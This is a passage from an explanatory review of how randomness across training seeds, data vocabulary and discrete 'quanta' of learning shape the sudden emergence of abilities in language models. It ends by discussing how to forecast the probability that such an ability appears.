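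Datasets differ in many other ways, so Kim and colleagues also changed the vocabulary within a single dataset. They kept the 20% of FineWeb-Edu documents that best matched seven target benchmarks and trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens. Average accuracy on the seven benchmarks was 61.9%, compared with 59.1% for models trained on randomly chosen documents. On four other benchmarks, it rose from 42.6% to 43.4%, which is less than the variation between training runs. With DCLM, the gain on the target benchmarks was about 4 points, and most of it remained after they removed documents that shared long word sequences with the test questions.

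The gains are real but mostly limited to the benchmarks that guided the selection. A developer who ranks datasets by such benchmarks may choose the one with the most similar vocabulary and see little improvement elsewhere. However, the experiment cannot separate the effect of familiar wording from that of knowledge, because documents that use the vocabulary of school science are also more likely to contain its facts. It also measured accuracy rather than task loss. If wording alone had lowered task loss much more on some datasets than on others, models trained on those datasets should have had different accuracies at the same task loss. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found roughly one curve of accuracy against task loss for all six of their datasets.

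Matching vocabulary did not predict the correct order of the datasets on a grammar test, the mathematics test MathQA or the multilingual benchmark Global PIQA.

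## Repeated training runs: abilities that appear in some runs and not in others

Two models with the same design, size and training data can end up with different abilities if their random seeds differ. The seed determines a model's initial parameters and usually the order of the training text. Most forecasters can afford only one run per size, so they treat its score as the score for that size.

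Loss varies little between training runs with different seeds. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five 300-million-parameter models with different seeds, and the standard deviation of their losses was only 0.008. Many benchmark scores are steady too. Among the ten 7-billion-parameter models that Madaan and colleagues trained, the standard deviation was 0.1 points on HellaSwag, 0.9 on ARC Challenge and 1.8 on HumanEval.

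Runs with similar scores can still disagree on individual questions. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was consistent except in two of the largest models, which had loss spikes during training. But agreement on individual answers was only about halfway between chance and perfect (Cohen's κ ≈ 0.5). At that level, two models that spread their answers evenly over four options would give the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

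### Two clusters of scores

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (posted in 2025, published in 2026), Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues studied abilities that some runs acquire and others lack. They trained small models to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They varied the depth from 1 to 12 layers and the width from 1 to 12 attention heads per layer, and trained each size with 200 random seeds. An attention head determines how much the model uses each earlier token when it processes the current one.

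At many sizes, some runs could add the longer numbers and others mostly failed, with few in between. The next table uses invented numbers to show how this can produce a jump. In it, successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and the share of successful runs rises steadily with size.

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score | One possible series of single runs |
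|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 31% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 45% | 43% | 5% | 90% |
| 4 | 70% | 65% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 82% | 90% | 90% |

A forecaster who trains one model per size has a 57% chance of seeing a single jump from 5% to 90%, at a size that depends on luck. The score has a 41% chance of falling back at least once, which would look like erratic scaling.

In the addition experiment, the most common score jumped in the same way, while the average rose more steadily. The share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs also rose gradually, except between two and three layers. Zhao and colleagues attribute that exception to a minimum capacity below which no run succeeds. Once models reach it, a cluster of successful runs appears abruptly, often well before most runs succeed.

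They also trained models to count from one number to another, with 250 seeds per size. As the models got wider, the average score first fell and then rose. Successful runs kept improving with width, but at first fewer runs succeeded. Average scores can therefore follow a U-shaped curve because the chance of success changes, even if successful models never get worse.

### What stayed split under continuous measures

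Exact-match accuracy on a 40-digit sum could exaggerate the gap between the clusters. Zhao and colleagues therefore recorded the highest loss on any token of each correct answer and averaged it over the test. They also tried the lowest probability the model assigned to any correct token. Both measures change gradually as a model's predictions change, but the runs still formed two clusters. On the counting task, the failed runs were more spread out.

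Because the team could not afford to train large language models repeatedly from scratch, they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They report 80 seeds per mixture, though an appendix gives 20 for the larger model.

When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near 0%, because they did not produce valid answers. At 10%, one cluster of runs still scored near 0% and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all the runs scored around chance or better. The larger model already did so consistently at 10%.

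This split mostly reflects whether a model had learned the answer format. A model that reached 25% had learned to give one of the four letters, which requires no knowledge of the subject. The losses on the correct answers also formed clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that their distribution had a single peak (p < 0.001), but learning the format would lower those losses as well. The training losses for the same kind of run had a single smooth peak, so they did not show the split.

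A grammar experiment shows that repeated training runs do not always give more similar results when the models are larger. The models were trained to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves "does" to the front, while the simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't". Most three-layer models scored around 70%. With six layers, most of the 80 runs scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

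### Attention patterns that form suddenly

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for what changes inside a model when an ability appears. They examined ten runs at each of the five Pythia sizes on four tasks:

- copying the last number of a repeated string
- completing a word fragment that appeared earlier in the prompt
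- continuing a numbered list
- naming the right person in a sentence about John and Mary

*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026) normally used one prompt per task and counted the ability as acquired once the correct token was the model's most likely choice. Some of the smaller models never learned the copying task, but models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned it in all ten runs at each size. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. In one run with 410 million parameters, the probability of the correct token stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 60% in a very short interval.

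Checkpoints were 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart for most of training, so a rise that looks instant could have taken up to 0.7% of the run. Early progress can also be hard to see in the probability, which stays near zero until the loss on the token is fairly low. Plotting the loss on that token would be a stricter test of whether the model was improving before the jump.

To test what caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took a head's attention pattern, meaning the weight it gives to each earlier token, from the checkpoint just after the jump and inserted it into the checkpoint just before. They tried each head separately, then inserted the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects together, which recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance. On the copying task, one of these heads gave most weight to the previous token and another to the token that the model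 had to copy.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the attention patterns and the answer improved. But they chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, and the earlier checkpoint may already have had everything else the task required. The experiment shows what was missing just before the jump, but not why the patterns formed then in one run and much later in another.

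Artificial tasks gave them more control, including one in which each output bit depended on a fixed subset of the 16 input bits. With 3 relevant bits, the loss on individual outputs stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. With 8, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but it learned the task in under 1,000 when the researchers pushed its attention toward the relevant bits. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits from 16 and 12,870 ways to choose 8, so the team suggests that training resembles a search among possible patterns.

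More heads also improved learning, and the team compares them to lottery tickets. If each head independently had a 5% chance of finding the right pattern, a model would succeed 34% of the time with 8 heads and 81% of the time with 32. Real tasks often require several heads to work together, so this calculation only illustrates how model size could gradually raise the chance of success.

### Many small jumps in a smooth loss curve

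If individual abilities appear suddenly, the overall loss can still fall smoothly, because each ability affects only a small part of the text. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory. (It is unrelated to quantization as a way to save memory.)

Their main assumption is that knowledge consists of indivisible units, or quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and the frequency with which text requires them follows a power law. In the simplest version, each token depends on one quantum, and the share of tokens that depend on quantum number k is

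p(k) = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes the shares sum to one. If learning a quantum lowers the loss on its tokens from b to a, then after n quanta the average loss is

L(n) = a + (b − a) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

For large n, the sum in brackets is nearly proportional to n^(−α). The table assumes α = 0.5 and a drop of 4 nats on the tokens that depend on each quantum.

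| Quanta learned | Average loss above its floor, nats | Drop in average loss from the last quantum, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | 1.53 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.0015 |
| 1,000 | 0.097 | 0.00005 |

An exact power law would divide the loss above the floor by 3.16 at every tenfold increase. Here the factors are 2.61, 3.09 and 3.16, so the combined steps soon come very close to a power law. The hundredth quantum lowers the loss on the tokens it applies to by 4 nats, but it lowers the average loss by less than the variation between seeds.

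If every quantum takes the same number of parameters, the loss also follows a power law in model size with exponent α. If the model must see each quantum a fixed number of times to learn it, the exponent for training data is α/(α+1). The Hoffmann formula has an exponent of 0.34 for parameters. The theory therefore predicts an exponent of 0.25 for data, and the fitted value is 0.28.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Larger networks learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency and usually in sudden steps, while the average loss fell along a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the dataset was designed to have separate subtasks.

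The theory fits real text less well. Across the Pythia models, loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. The researchers explain this by assuming that the latter depend on many quanta, but concede that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They had one run per size and note that some of the sharp drops could be noise.

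Later work disputes other parts of the theory. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives similar power laws from a model in which networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel, so a smooth loss curve is not evidence that quanta are learned in sudden steps. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers can identify quanta only after training, and that the theory usually ignores how skills depend on one another.

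The original theory also has no role for chance, since models of the same size should learn the same quanta. Adding chance to the theory can explain how runs with almost equal loss differ in ability. Suppose that in the example above, a coin toss decides whether a run learns each of the quanta from 51 to 200. Two runs would typically differ on about 75 of these quanta, but the standard deviation of average loss across runs would be only about 0.01 nats.

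### Which jumps each explanation covers

The metric argument applies when a model's probabilities improve smoothly but the scoring rule doesn't show it, as with exact-match accuracy on GPT-3's arithmetic. It cannot explain why models of the same size form separate clusters under a continuous measure. If a jump disappears when researchers rescore the same models, differences between seeds did not cause it. Both effects may contribute to the same published curve, and to separate them a forecaster needs several runs at each model size, with every run scored on a continuous measure.

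The evidence for two clusters comes mostly from small models and narrow tasks. Baherwani and colleagues caution that their Pythia models all have fewer than a billion parameters and that the tasks are elementary. Benchmark averages in larger models appear to vary less between runs. Three runs of 3-billion-parameter models in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% over a set of benchmarks. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found larger differences, of 2 to 4 points, in models with 1.3 billion parameters, but these are still far smaller than the gap between success and failure on the addition task.

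A benchmark score can stay steady across runs even if individual abilities vary randomly, because a benchmark usually draws on many skills, and gains in some offset losses in others. The score should split into two clusters only if one skill decides many questions. Answering by letter is such a skill, and it causes the split on MMLU. The ten models from Madaan and colleagues could not test this, because they all still scored at chance when answering by letter. Their 13-billion-parameter model did jump above chance, but they trained it only once, so the timing of the jump could have been partly luck.

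A rare failure can easily go unseen in a handful of runs. If 10% of runs fail to acquire an ability, there is a 73% chance that three runs will all succeed and a 35% chance that ten will. Nobody has published hundreds of full training runs at the scale of a commercial model, so we don't know how often such models fail to acquire an ability by chance.

The order in which abilities appear may be easier to predict than their timing. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) covers six model sizes, each trained with three seeds. The point at which a model learned a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps, but models always learned easy tasks before hard ones.

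### Forecasting a probability of success

When outcomes form two clusters, a forecast needs a probability of success and a separate score for each outcome. A forecaster can train several models at each small size, extrapolate the share that succeed, and fit another curve to the scores of the successful runs. The expected score is then

expected score = P × (score if successful) + (1 − P) × (score if not)

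where P is the forecast probability of success. If P is 80%, a successful model scores 70% and a failed one 25%, the expected score is 61%. Hardly any model would score 61%, so the forecast should give both outcomes and their probabilities.

Estimating P takes many runs. If 3 of 10 runs succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 7% to 65%. If 60 of 200 succeed, it narrows to about 24% to 37%. That many runs may be feasible for a tiny model but not for one near the size of the target, so the forecaster still has to extrapolate from smaller models.

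The method also doesn't work below the minimum capacity, because every run fails there and the share of successes has no trend to extrapolate. In the counting experiment, every one-layer model failed on longer sequences despite near-perfect accuracy on the lengths it had trained on. A forecaster with only those models would have the same problem as a forecaster whose models all have losses above a threshold.

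A rare success can be more informative to a safety team than the average, because one successful run in 200 proves that models of that size can acquire the ability, even if most runs show no sign of it. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn against relying on a single model to show what a given size can do.

A single large run can't confirm or refute a forecast that an ability has an 80% chance of appearing. Researchers would need many such forecasts to check whether the abilities appear about 80% of the time. The forecasts would have to cover several training runs, because abilities within one model may depend on the same attention pattern and so appear or fail to appear together.
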